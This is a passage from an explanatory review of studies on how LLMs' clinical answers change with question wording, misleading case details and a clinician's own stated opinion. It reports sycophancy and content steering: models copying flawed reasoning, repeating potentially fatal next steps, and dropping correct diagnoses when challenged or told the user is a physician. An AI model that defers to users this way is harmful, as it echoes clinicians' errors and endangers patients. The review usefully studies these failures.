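In the example, the second wording changed the chance of a scan by 20 percentage points, enough to change the advice for one patient in five, but agreement fell by only 4 points, from 60% to 56%. The fall is small because it equals the square of the change in probability (0.2² = 0.04). A reader who treats the gap in agreement as the size of the wording effect will therefore underestimate it, whereas a study without repeated runs exaggerates it.

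### Positive and negative questions

In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) compared how models answered reworded and repeated questions. They used 368 Cochrane reviews, which pool the results of clinical trials, to write 6,614 pairs of questions about treatments. One question in each pair was positive ("Does X work for Y?") and the other negative ("Does X not work for Y?"). Eight models answered them, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, two versions of Qwen3 and two small medical models. Both questions in a pair came with the same evidence, the abstracts of the trials in the review.

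Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then classified each answer by whether it put the medical outcome higher, lower or the same with the treatment, or left it uncertain. Two answers agreed if they fell into the same category. For the comparison, the researchers sent the positive question twice.

| Questions | Agreement, positive wording repeated | Agreement, positive against negative | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
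| All questions in technical language | 76.2% | 72.0% | 0.80 |
| Single questions | 75.4% | 72.4% | 0.85 |
| Four-message conversations | 78.4% | 70.7% | 0.67 |
| Questions in plain language | 75.5% | 71.9% | 0.81 |

The odds ratios come from a logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds. The coefficient for opposed wording was −0.219, so the odds ratio is e^(−0.219), or 0.80. The raw figures give the same ratio, since the odds of agreement were 3.20 (76.2 to 23.8) with repeated wording and 2.57 (72.0 to 28.0) with opposed wording.

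Measured by a simple count, the effect is small. Opposed wording added about four disagreements per 100 pairs to the 24 that occurred without any change of wording. The underlying shift could be larger. If pairs of negative questions produce matching answers as often as pairs of positive ones, a gap of 4.2 points could mean that the wording changed the probability of an answer by about 20 percentage points on every question (√0.042 ≈ 0.20). It could also mean that the wording completely reversed the answer on four questions in 100 and had no effect on the rest. The second case would be harder for a doctor to guard against, but both would produce the same averages.

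The effect was larger in conversations than in single questions. In the positive and negative versions of each conversation, the user asked how effective or ineffective the treatment was, mentioned a friend's experience and online testimonials, asked the model to confirm that the treatment was safe or dangerous, and finally thanked it for a recommendation. The gap between the versions generally widened as the conversation went on, though GPT-5.1 and one of the medical models seemed to be exceptions. By the last message, the versions differed in much more than wording, because one user had reported good experiences and the other bad ones. Some single questions also differed in more than wording, such as those that began with a family member's opinion. But among the question types, "How effective is X for Y?" and its negative had the largest effect, and neither includes anyone's opinion or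 experience.

Yun and colleagues designed the questions to imitate patients, and few doctors would ask how ineffective a drug is. But medical vocabulary alone is unlikely to make the answers to a doctor's questions less sensitive to wording. Agreement fell by 4.6 points on technical questions and 3.6 points on the same questions in plain language, a difference small enough to be chance. Clinicians' tools might also be more sensitive than this experiment suggests, because Yun and colleagues held the documents fixed, while a tool that searches for its own documents may retrieve different studies for a negative question. The experiment measured only whether two answers agreed. It did not test which wording brought the answer closer to the Cochrane review's conclusion, or whether a clinician would have acted differently on either answer.

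### Tone, typing errors and gender

Clinicians also pass on other people's wording when they use an LLM to draft a reply to a patient's message. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, changed features of such messages that should not affect care. They tested GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med on about 200 messages, some written for cancer patients by GPT-4 and some posted on a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice.

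The researchers recorded three recommendations from each answer: whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed a test, referral or other resource. The figures below show how much more often, in percentage points, these recommendations changed after rewording than between repeated runs of the original message.

| Change to the message | Manage at home | Come in | Test or other resource |
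|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language ("wow", "really") | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Uncertain language ("kind of", "maybe") | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Patient's gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Patient's gender removed | 7.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Typing errors and extra spaces are the cleanest test because they cannot carry clinical information. Uncertain language might carry some, since a patient who "maybe" has chest pain has reported something slightly different from one who has it. An LLM rewrote the messages for the first four rows and may have altered more than the tone, although the researchers checked samples of the rewritten messages.

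Many of the changes made the advice more dangerous. Across all the rewordings, the models wrongly told patients to manage at home about 4 percentage points more often than in repeated runs of the original messages. When the researchers added extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients. Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so a developer who tested only accuracy would have missed the problem. Accuracy did fall by about 7 percentage points on a separate set of 1,333 cases in which the models had to name a diagnosis.

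Accuracy can stay the same while many answers change. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and rewording turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, the score is still 60. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports this pattern in four AI systems that answer questions about pathology slides. Paraphrasing the questions changed between 8% and 23% of the answers but had no detectable effect on accuracy.

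Wording can affect human readers too. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, gave similar rewordings to four models and 36 medical students. They concluded that the models were more sensitive to changes in gender and style, and the students to changes in format. The students recommended fewer tests and more self-care when they read a case as an AI-written summary or conversation. A doctor who reads a model's summary instead of the chart may therefore also be influenced by its wording.

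The comparison on gender and style is weakened by its use of mutual information, which measures how well a reader's answer to one version predicts the answer to another. A model that gave every patient the same recommendation would be perfectly stable but would score zero. The models hardly ever recommended managing at home and nearly always recommended a test, so some of their apparent instability may come from the measure.

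### Cases known to mislead people

Psychologists have long known that doctors' choices depend on how a case is presented. In *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, Wang and Redelmeier (2024) tested whether LLMs make the same mistakes. For each of ten well-known biases, they wrote two versions of a vignette, one designed to trigger the bias. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro answered both versions as 500 imaginary clinicians who differed in specialty, experience, gender and place of work.

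In *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, Petrova (2025) found that GPT-4 showed nine of the ten biases tested. It recommended lung cancer surgery in 75% of responses when the vignette gave the survival rate and in 12% when it gave the equivalent death rate. The gap was 63 percentage points, compared with 34 among physicians in earlier research. The order of information also affected GPT-4's answers. It always listed pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, as a possible diagnosis when a case began with the patient coughing up blood, but only 26% of the time when the case began with the patient's history of chronic lung disease.

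The tenth bias is ignoring how common a disease is when interpreting a screening test. GPT-4 did better than people usually do, calculating the probability of disease correctly in 94% of responses when the disease was common and 93% when it was rare.

By the formula above, a 63-point shift would lower agreement by 40 points, almost ten times the gap that Yun and colleagues found. The choice of cases is one likely reason for the difference. Wang and Redelmeier asked for judgements on situations that already mislead people, while Yun and colleagues supplied the evidence and averaged over hundreds of ordinary treatments.

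The 63-point gap also comes from a single vignette. The imaginary clinicians' characteristics made no significant difference to the answers, so the 500 responses are closer to repeated runs of one model than to the views of 500 doctors. With that many runs, chance can't explain the gap, but they are little evidence about other operations or other models. Gemini showed no framing effect on the same case, and on some other cases its bias was the opposite of people's. Clinicians who have learned how one model responds to wording can't assume that another will respond the same way.

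### A misleading detail

The physicians in Wang and Redelmeier's comparison came from older studies. Nadkarni and Omar, in *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI*, describe an experiment from Mount Sinai in New York that gave clinicians and models the same cases. Each case had four possible diagnoses and came in two versions, one with an added detail that pointed towards a less likely diagnosis. In one example, a 22-year-old man has had a fever, cough and muscle aches for five days, and the most probable diagnosis is an ordinary respiratory infection. The added detail is that he came back from Nigeria about a week earlier, which suggests malaria.

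Forty-seven clinicians, including eight medical students, each answered 24 cases drawn from a set of 21. The researchers tested 22 models on the same 21 cases in June 2026.

| | Chose the misleading diagnosis, without the detail | Chose the misleading diagnosis, with the detail | Correct, without the detail | Correct, with the detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.0% | 27.8% | 86.3% | 54.6% |
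| All models | 1.4% | 84.9% | 90.9% | 12.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.1% | 59.4% | 99.1% | 39.0% |

Every model chose the misleading diagnosis more often than the clinicians did, including GPT-5.5, which had the lowest rate of the models at 53.6%. The three strongest models did better than the clinicians when the case left out the misleading detail, but worse when it was included. A doctor who had come to trust one of these models on straightforward cases would have had no warning that such a detail could mislead it.

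However, the 21 shared cases make the models look more sensitive to the detail than they were overall. The researchers wrote 100 cases and gave them all to the models. Across the full set, the detail raised the three strongest models' rate of misleading diagnoses from 22.6% to 50.7%, an increase of 28 points, compared with 59 on the shared cases. On the other 79 cases, the increase works out to about 20 points, but there are no clinician results to compare it with.

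The detail is also a new fact, so this is not strictly a framing effect. A trip to Nigeria makes malaria more likely, and a doctor would need to rule it out urgently in a man with a fever. The experiment counts "malaria" as an error because the question asked for the most probable diagnosis. The same answer might be safer as advice on what to test for.

The experiment also tested wording more directly, by varying the instructions while keeping the cases the same. When a misleading detail was present, the three strongest models were correct in 44.7% of cases with a neutral instruction. An instruction to favour common diseases and give vivid details little weight raised this to 68.5%. An instruction to avoid missing rare or serious diseases, which a cautious doctor might easily write, lowered it to 23.5%. Because every detail in the experiment was misleading, the results cannot show how often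 the instruction to favour common diseases would lead a model to dismiss a real case of malaria.

In other experiments, the effect of distracting details ranged from small to very large. In *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*, a news report from the Radiological Society of North America, ten models answered 400 questions in the style of a radiology board exam. A prominent but misleading fact lowered average accuracy from 84.8% to 80.4% on text questions and from 59.5% to 19.9% on questions with images. *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models* reports that irrelevant details misled nine models, but medical abbreviations mostly did not, which is somewhat reassuring for clinicians who type in shorthand.

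### One question in four wordings

As an illustration, take a 40-year-old man who has had back pain spreading down one leg for two weeks. He has no weakness, numbness or bladder trouble. His doctor wants to know whether to order an MRI scan, and could put the question in any of these ways after describing the case:

| Wording | Question |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Should he have an MRI scan now? |
| Leading | A spinal surgeon told me he definitely needs an MRI scan now. Does he? |
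| Negative | Is it unnecessary for him to have an MRI scan now? |
| Irrelevant detail | His uncle died of bone cancer. Should he have an MRI scan now? |

No study has tested these four questions, but existing results suggest that even the neutral wording may not give the same answer twice. In Yun and colleagues' experiment, two answers to the same question disagreed about a quarter of the time, although the questions were about evidence for treatments rather than a particular patient.

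The leading version would probably produce more recommendations to scan. In the radiology experiment, a confident, expert-like statement lowered average accuracy on text questions from 84.8% to 63.7%, the largest drop among the three kinds of misleading wording. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) reports that GPT-4o was less accurate when the prompt stated an outside opinion assertively. If the surgeon were right, following the surgeon's opinion would improve the answer. The doctor may also state her own view, which raises the separate problem of sycophancy.

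Yun and colleagues' results predict that the negative version will conflict with the neutral answer slightly more often, with perhaps four extra conflicts in 100 pairs. They don't predict which way the answer will change, because the researchers measured only whether the answers matched. A hurried reader could also misread the answer, because "yes" now means that the man does not need a scan.

The uncle's illness should make almost no difference. But the Mount Sinai experiment, which included family history among its details, suggests that mentioning the illness could make a model more likely to suggest a spinal tumour and therefore a scan. The size of that effect is hard to predict because the experiments differ so widely.

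The doctor could not measure the effect of wording by trying two versions once each. If the model recommended a scan in 30% of runs with the neutral question and 50% with the leading one, she would need about 90 runs of each to have a good chance of telling the difference from luck. But if the two answers conflict, she can at least conclude that the model's recommendation is not settled and that she needs to make the decision herself.

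### Are newer models steadier?

The strongest recent models give consistent answers to simple paraphrases. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) tested models that read both images and text on four equivalent prompts written in different styles of clinical documentation. Agreement was measured with kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. When the prompts included patients' histories, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.964 and GPT-5 scored 0.947, while weaker open models were much less consistent. Older models varied far more. A study by Hager and colleagues, cited in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026), found that phrasing changed clinical models' performance by 8% to 50%.

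Progress is less clear when the wording pushes towards an answer. Opposed questions lowered agreement in all eight models that Yun and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.1. In the Mount Sinai experiment, GPT-5.4 chose the misleading diagnosis in 92.5% of the shared cases that had an added detail, and GPT-5.5 in 53.6%. This was a large improvement, but GPT-5.5's rate was still nearly twice the clinicians'. Stronger models released since then may do better. However, *FramingQA* (2026), which tested nine open models on questions from medicine and other fields, found that models with high accuracy on each version of a question could still change their answers between versions.

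Reasoning might help too. Many recent models can work through a problem step by step before they answer, but the Mount Sinai researchers switched this off so that all 22 models ran the same way. Their figures may therefore overstate the risk for clinicians who leave it on. In the radiology experiment, reasoning models were more accurate overall, and misleading wording disproportionately hurt models without reasoning on questions with images. But *LLM Reasoning Does Not Protect Against Clinical Cognitive Biases* compared two open models with their reasoning versions on 1,273 vignettes and found no consistent protection.

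*Artificial intelligence chain-of-thought reasoning in nuanced medical scenarios* later tested reasoning models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google on ten medical scenarios and compared their answers with those of 2,507 physicians. One model reduced six of the ten biases, but it did so by giving almost the same recommendation every time. The models' answers also differed significantly from the physicians' in every scenario. A clinician who asks such a model a question twice, or in two different ways, may get the same answer both times, even if experienced doctors disagree on it.

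## What happens when clinicians put their own opinion in the question

When doctors ask a colleague for a second opinion, they often say what they already think, and many will do the same with an LLM. Unlike a typing error or a negatively worded question, a doctor's opinion can be useful evidence, because she has examined the patient and may have noticed something she did not type. But a model that relies too heavily on her opinion will repeat it back to her, and she may take this as independent support.

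### The same cases with and without a clinician's reasoning

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured both the benefit and the harm. They took 61 hospital cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published since January 2024 and kept only the description of the patient, without the experts' discussion. They tested eight models at 21 settings, which differed mainly in how much step-by-step reasoning the model could do before answering. Each setting received every case in three versions, 20 times each:

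- **Case alone:** the description of the patient.
- **Expert reasoning:** the description, a list of possible diagnoses that included the right one, and sensible next steps, all based on the published discussion.
- **Flawed reasoning:** the description, the same list without the right diagnosis, and next steps that an inexperienced doctor might propose.

The flawed version is labelled "adversarial" in the paper, but it represents an honest colleague who has not thought of the right disease. The model had to give its own ranked list of three to seven diagnoses. When the prompt included a clinician's reasoning, it also included an instruction not to mimic the clinician.

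Expert reasoning raised the share of lists that contained the right diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average, with a clear gain at all 21 settings. Flawed reasoning lowered it by 5.4 points on average, with a clear loss at 14 of the 21.

| Model and setting | Case alone | With expert reasoning | With flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 91.7% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.5% | 87.4% | 27.3% |
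| GPT-5, no reasoning | 75.5% | 95.8% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 82.5% | 96.8% | 80.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no extended reasoning | 70.5% | 89.8% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 78.9% | 88.1% | 79.1% |

GPT-4o lost more than half of its correct lists, while Gemini 3 Pro lost none. But Gemini 3 Pro also gained the least from the expert, omitting the right diagnosis 12% of the time even when it was in the prompt. Reasoning for longer made GPT-5 and Qwen3 less vulnerable to flawed reasoning in the prompt but had no consistent effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. But some models may have seen these published cases in training, which would have helped them keep the right diagnosis and made the losses look smaller.

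Sharing an opinion may not usually be worthwhile, even though the average gain is nearly four times the average loss. When the expert's list already included the right diagnosis, getting it back from the model added little, although the model was also more likely to rank it first. Clinicians who have missed the diagnosis need the model's help most, and sharing their reasoning made that help less likely. GPT-4o would have given them the missing diagnosis 57% of the time if they had sent only the case, but 27% of the time if they had added their own list.

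### Content steering

Lopez and colleagues define content steering as a model's reuse of a clinician's diagnoses or plans beyond what the model would have produced alone. They need this comparison because two competent doctors would also agree on much of a list. Suppose a clinician lists five diagnoses. If the model would have named two of them by itself but names four after seeing her list, the steering is two diagnoses, or 40% of her list.

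When the models had only the case, 65.8% of their answers included at least three diagnoses from the expert's list. After they received the list, 93.5% did. For next steps, the percentage rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

Sycophancy can be easier to notice than content steering because a doctor can see that the model is agreeing with her when it says she is right. With content steering, she sees two matching lists and may reasonably assume that the model reached its list independently. The instruction not to mimic the clinician did not prevent the copying, and it could make that assumption more likely because a doctor who knew about it would expect an independent answer.

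Content steering also explains part of the gain from expert reasoning. A program that always copied the clinician's list would score 100% with the expert's list and 0% with the flawed one. GPT-4o's scores moved a long way towards both figures, which suggests much copying. Gemini 3 Pro gained 9 points with the expert's list and lost nothing with the flawed one, which looks more like careful use of advice. But it could also have kept its own list and added a few of the clinician's suggestions, since it had room for seven diagnoses. Lopez and colleagues say that no experiment can easily separate reasoning from copying when the clinician's input contains the answer.

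### Reasoning from real clinicians

The researchers had constructed the reasoning for these cases, so they also tested GPT-4o on lists that 28 clinicians had written for six vignettes from Goh and colleagues' trial. In 25 of the 92 lists, the clinician had missed the right diagnosis and the steps needed to reach it. On the same cases, GPT-4o included the right diagnosis in 482 of 500 answers (96%) without the clinicians' reasoning and in 306 (61%) with it.

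One vignette accounted for 158 of the 176 lost diagnoses. On that case, GPT-4o's rate of including the correct diagnosis fell from 90.0% to 2.2% when the prompt contained a clinician's reasoning. Nine of the 14 clinicians who worked on it had missed the diagnosis, so most of them needed the model's help. On another vignette, eight of 12 clinicians missed the diagnosis, but GPT-4o still included it every time. A clinician therefore can't judge her risk from the average effect, because her mistake may have no effect on the model's answer in one case and remove the correct diagnosis almost every time in another.

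### Harmful next steps

The flawed reasoning for the 61 hospital cases also contained 246 next steps that could harm the patient. Clinicians graded the steps on a World Health Organization scale from mild harm to death. Giving heparin to the man with an undiagnosed aortic dissection would be in the most serious group. The table shows the share of these steps that appeared in at least one of a model's 20 answers.

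| Model and setting | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.8% | 87.9% | 90.2% | 77.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.5% | 90.9% | 82.0% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 59.3% | 48.5% | 37.7% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 39.0% | 34.3% | 31.1% | 11.1% |
| Average of all 21 settings | 58.4% | 54.6% | 41.0% | 32.1% |

At 14 of the 21 settings, the models repeated fewer steps with each increase in severity. But GPT-4o and Llama still repeated more than three-quarters of the potentially fatal steps.

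These percentages overstate what a doctor would see in a single answer, because a step counted even if it appeared in only one of 20 runs. They also include steps that a model might have proposed without the clinician's input. The share of harmful steps in an average GPT-4o answer was 34.2 percentage points higher when the prompt included the flawed reasoning than when it contained the case alone. For Gemini 3 Pro, the increase was about half a point at most, so the clinician's suggestions probably contributed little to the percentages in its row of the table.

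### Arguing with the model

Clinicians can also challenge an answer they disagree with. Lopez and colleagues studied this by asking a model to choose one diagnosis from its own list, provided that the list contained the right one. If it chose wrongly, they sent a message arguing for the right diagnosis. If it chose correctly, they argued for a wrong diagnosis that the published experts had found hard to dismiss. Both messages gave five supporting reasons that fitted the case. The researchers then calculated two measures:

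Corrigibility = runs in which the model switched to the right diagnosis ÷ all runs in which it was first wrong

Resilience = runs in which the model kept the right diagnosis ÷ all runs in which it was first right

These are RAIR and RSR with the roles reversed, so the clinician advises the model. A perfect model would score 100% on both.

| Model and setting | Corrigibility | Resilience | Chance the doctor is right if the model gives in |
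|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 3.0% | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 0.4% | 50% |
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 93.5% | 25.4% | 56% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4% | 54.3% | 65% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 26.3% | 93.8% | 81% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 11.9% | 93.4% | 64% |

The last column applies the experiment's rates to a disagreement in which either the doctor or the model is right, with a 50% chance of each:

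Chance the doctor is right = corrigibility ÷ (corrigibility + 1 − resilience)

GPT-4o switches to the view of nearly everyone who disagrees with it, so a doctor learns almost nothing when it does. GPT-5 with high reasoning switches much less often, so the doctor learns more from its agreement. But a low switching rate is not enough on its own, because Qwen3 with reasoning switched even less often, yet did so for good arguments less than twice as often as for bad ones.

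The models that accepted correction most readily were usually also the easiest to mislead. One likely reason is that good and bad arguments looked alike. Each came from a clinician, named a plausible disease and listed findings that supported it. If a model can't tell which argument is better, changing its answer more readily leads it to accept more mistakes as well as more corrections.

High reasoning appears to have made GPT-5 less likely to change its answer, but no better at distinguishing corrections from misleading arguments. Its d′, which measures that ability, fell from about 1.2 without reasoning to 0.9 with high reasoning. This comparison is rough because the corrections and the misleading arguments concerned different runs, and the mistakes that remained after more reasoning may have been harder to correct.

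At 20 of the 21 settings, the models accepted weak wrong diagnoses less often than plausible ones. Even so, GPT-4o accepted 78.5% of arguments for diagnoses that were not on the experts' list.

Training may be able to make models better at rejecting bad requests without making them worse at handling reasonable ones. In *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts*, Mass General Brigham researchers trained two models to reject 99% to 100% of requests for misinformation. The models did not start rejecting reasonable requests and still performed well on ten tests of general and biomedical knowledge. However, rejecting a request for false information is probably easier than judging a colleague's plausible argument about a difficult case.

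The safer way for clinicians to state an opinion differs between models. GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned its correct answer 45.7% of the time when the message gave reasons for the wrong diagnosis, compared with 16.5% when the message only named the diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave in less often with reasons (42.9%) than without them (73.9%). Lopez and colleagues suggest that the Claude models may examine reasons critically but treat a bare statement as an expert's judgement, though they did not test this explanation.

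Experiments with simulated patients suggest that a model can also change its answer when the user expresses doubt without giving an opinion. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Patients who expressed mild doubt without naming another disease changed the model's leading diagnosis more often than most patients who named one. If models respond to doctors in the same way, a changed answer after "Are you sure?" is weak evidence that the first answer was wrong.

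### Claiming to be a physician

Some models are more likely to change a correct answer when the person challenging it claims medical expertise. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) studied this in August 2026 with five open models and 500 medical questions. When a model answered correctly, the user replied with a false claim and presented themselves as a physician, a medical student, a nurse or a layperson.

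| Claimed role | Model gave in | Odds compared with a layperson |
|---|---|---|
| Layperson | 5.1% | 1 |
| Nurse | 5.8% | 1.23 |
| Medical student | 8.2% | 2.19 |
| Physician | 9.0% | 2.62 |

Calculated directly from the percentages, a physician's odds are only about 1.9 times a layperson's, rather than 2.62 times. The higher figure comes from a statistical model that compares roles while accounting for differences between questions and between LLMs. The LLMs were far more likely to give in on some questions than on others, and averaging over such different questions makes an odds ratio look smaller.

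The choice of LLM mattered more than the role. A version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output gave in to 20.8% of users claiming to be physicians and 9.8% of laypeople. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 0.5% and 0.3%. Authority probably doesn't fully explain the effect of role, because medical students had nearly as much influence as physicians. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı, 2026) cites a study of five leading models in which vulnerable users, such as a medical student, had more influence than authority figures.

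Giving a physician's opinion more weight can be reasonable, since a physician is more likely than a layperson to be right about medicine. Ping and colleagues' experiment shows that this extra weight made the models more likely to accept a challenge when the physician was wrong. It can't show whether the models gave physicians too much weight overall, because every challenge in the experiment was false.

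Models given a verified answer in their hidden instructions still gave in to 6.3% of challenges, compared with 7.8% without it. A tool that retrieves the correct guideline could therefore still depart from it when a doctor objects. Claims backed by several fake sources misled the models more often than unsupported claims when they appeared in the first message (3.1% compared with 2.0%), but less often when they challenged an answer already given (5.7% compared with 8.7%). The models' written reasoning suggests that they examined the fake evidence more closely when it came as a challenge.

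Geduk and colleagues found a much larger effect when the prompt presented the opinion as a specialist's. They gave five models 200 dental and jaw imaging cases in Turkish, half with images and half in words only. The models were right in 58.8% of cases without a suggestion and 47.8% when the prompt suggested a wrong diagnosis. When the prompt attributed the same diagnosis to a specialist radiologist, accuracy fell to 35.5%. The models' stated confidence still averaged 76.7% and was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

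In cases they would have gotten wrong anyway, the models also switched to the specialist's wrong diagnosis about 37% to 66% of the time, depending on the model. This doesn't lower accuracy, but it can still do harm by removing a disagreement that might have led the doctor to reconsider her diagnosis.

### When the model's agreement reassures the doctor

Sycophancy or content steering can make a model repeat the clinician's mistake, and automation bias can then make her more confident in it. Geduk and colleagues describe a loop in which the clinician's assumption shapes the answer, which then seems to confirm it. They did not test the whole loop, and Lopez and colleagues did not measure what clinicians decided after reading the answers. But Qazi and colleagues' planted-error trial showed that clinicians do follow wrong advice, and they may be even less likely to question advice that matches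 what they already believe.

An invented example shows how much an adviser's independence matters. Suppose a doctor asks an adviser to check a diagnosis that is 70% likely to be right. An independent adviser would agree with 80% of right diagnoses and 10% of wrong ones, while an echoing adviser would agree with 95% and 75%. The table shows what would happen with 1,000 such patients.

| | Independent adviser | Echoing adviser |
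|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a right diagnosis (700 patients) | 560 | 665 |
| Agrees with a wrong diagnosis (300 patients) | 30 | 225 |
| Agrees in total | 590 | 890 |
| Diagnosis is right when the adviser agrees | 560 ÷ 590 = 95% | 665 ÷ 890 = 75% |

Bayes' rule gives the same result:

Odds after agreement = odds before × (chance of agreement if right ÷ chance of agreement if wrong)

The odds that the diagnosis is right start at 70 to 30, or 2.33. If the independent adviser agrees, the odds rise by a factor of 8 (80 ÷ 10), to a probability of about 95%. If the echoing adviser agrees, they rise by a factor of only 1.27 (95 ÷ 75), to a probability of about 75%.

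The doctor sees the same agreement either way. If she mistakes an echo of her own opinion for independent support, she will expect one diagnosis in 20 to be wrong when one in four is. Experience may not correct her, because the echoing adviser supports her right diagnoses more often than the independent one does. She would have to check how often each adviser supports her wrong diagnoses.

An adviser that echoes the clinician's opinion can be worse than no adviser if it persuades her to stop investigating. Suppose that whenever she is less than 90% sure, she orders a test that always reveals the truth. Without an adviser, she is only 70% sure, so she tests all 1,000 patients and finds all 300 of her mistakes. With the independent adviser, she skips 590 tests and misses 30 mistakes. With the echoing adviser, whose agreement makes her 95% sure, she skips 890 tests and misses 225 mistakes.

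Disagreement from either adviser deserves attention. The clinician's diagnosis has a 34% chance of being right when the independent adviser disagrees with it, and a 32% chance when the echoing adviser does. But the echoing adviser gives her far fewer useful warnings, because it disagrees with only 75 of her 300 wrong diagnoses, while the independent adviser disagrees with 270.

### Reducing the model's deference

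Lopez and colleagues tested two prompt changes, separately and together, on GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The first added a statement beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the clinician's reasoning. The second told the model in its hidden instructions that the user was an inexperienced clinician prone to omissions and errors.

Without these changes, flawed reasoning lowered the share of lists with the right diagnosis by 10.4 percentage points for GPT-5, 3.2 for Claude and 2.9 for Gemini. Either change removed the loss in all three models, and neither reduced the large benefit of expert reasoning. With the statement of uncertainty, Claude even included the right diagnosis slightly more often than with the case alone (73.0% compared with 70.5%). But the changes did little to move the right diagnosis to the top of GPT-5's or Gemini's list, so a doctor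 who reads only the first suggestion would miss much of the benefit.

The changes also reduced how often the models repeated harmful steps, though less reliably for the most dangerous ones. The table gives the average for the three models.

| Severity of harm | In at least one of 20 answers: before | After | In more than half of the answers: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 53.1% | 20.7% | 23.2% | 2.8% |
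| Moderate | 53.5% | 19.0% | 24.2% | 1.2% |
| Severe | 31.1% | 23.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% |
| Death | 29.6% | 23.5% | 3.7% | 2.9% |

GPT-5 was the hardest to improve. With the original prompts, it repeated 40.7% of the potentially fatal steps at least once. With the changed prompts, it repeated between 37.0% and 51.9%, so at least one of the changes made it worse.

A doctor who has settled on the wrong diagnosis may feel sure of it, so she is unlikely to add a statement of doubt when she most needs one. The statement did not reduce the benefit of good reasoning in this experiment, so software could add it automatically. It might not work as well elsewhere, since Zuo and colleagues found that changes to the prompt brought only limited and inconsistent improvements when simulated patients insisted on a wrong explanation.

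Lopez and colleagues also tried asking the same question 20 times and keeping only the clinician's next steps that appeared in more than half of the answers. On average across the 21 settings, this filter reduced the share of harmful steps as follows:

| Severity of harm | In at least one answer | Kept by the filter | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% | 62.7% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% | 57.9% |
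| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% | 76.3% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% | 83.5% |

The filter also removed some good advice. When the models were given the expert's reasoning, the filter kept 73.1% of the expert's 214 helpful steps and removed 20.5%. The other 6.4% had not appeared in any answer. The Gemini models, which repeated the fewest harmful steps, kept only 51.4% to 55.1% of the helpful ones.

The reductions overstate the benefit to a doctor who would otherwise ask once, because their baseline counts every harmful step that appeared in any of 20 answers. The filter removes a step that appears in two of the 20, but she would have had only a 10% chance of seeing that step in a single answer. The filter also makes frequent mistakes certain to appear. It always keeps a step that appears in 12 of the 20, which she would have had a 60% chance of seeing if she had asked once.

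This is a serious weakness with models that consistently copy the clinician. After filtering, GPT-4o still repeated 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps and Llama 33.3%. For models like these, Lopez and colleagues recommend that clinicians ask for the model's diagnoses before sharing their own opinion.

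## Interfaces and workflows that reduce over-reliance

A good design makes clinicians reject more wrong advice without making them reject more right advice, so RSR rises and RAIR does not fall. Lopez and colleagues tested uncertainty statements and a majority filter, which change the answer before clinicians see it. Other designs change how clinicians receive the answer, for example by attaching a warning or requiring them to give their own answer first.

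### Warning signals

Qazi and colleagues followed their planted-error trial with a test of warning signals, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (posted June 2026). Seventy-two physicians with training in LLMs worked through six vignettes and could open a recommendation from GPT-5.1 for each. The researchers put serious errors in three of the six recommendations. A control group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw a note giving the model's accuracy on standard medical benchmarks, and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured light.

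Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This gain is about half the 14-point drop that planted errors caused in the first trial, though the two trials used different models and physicians. The confidence interval ranges from a trivial gain to one nearly as large as that drop.

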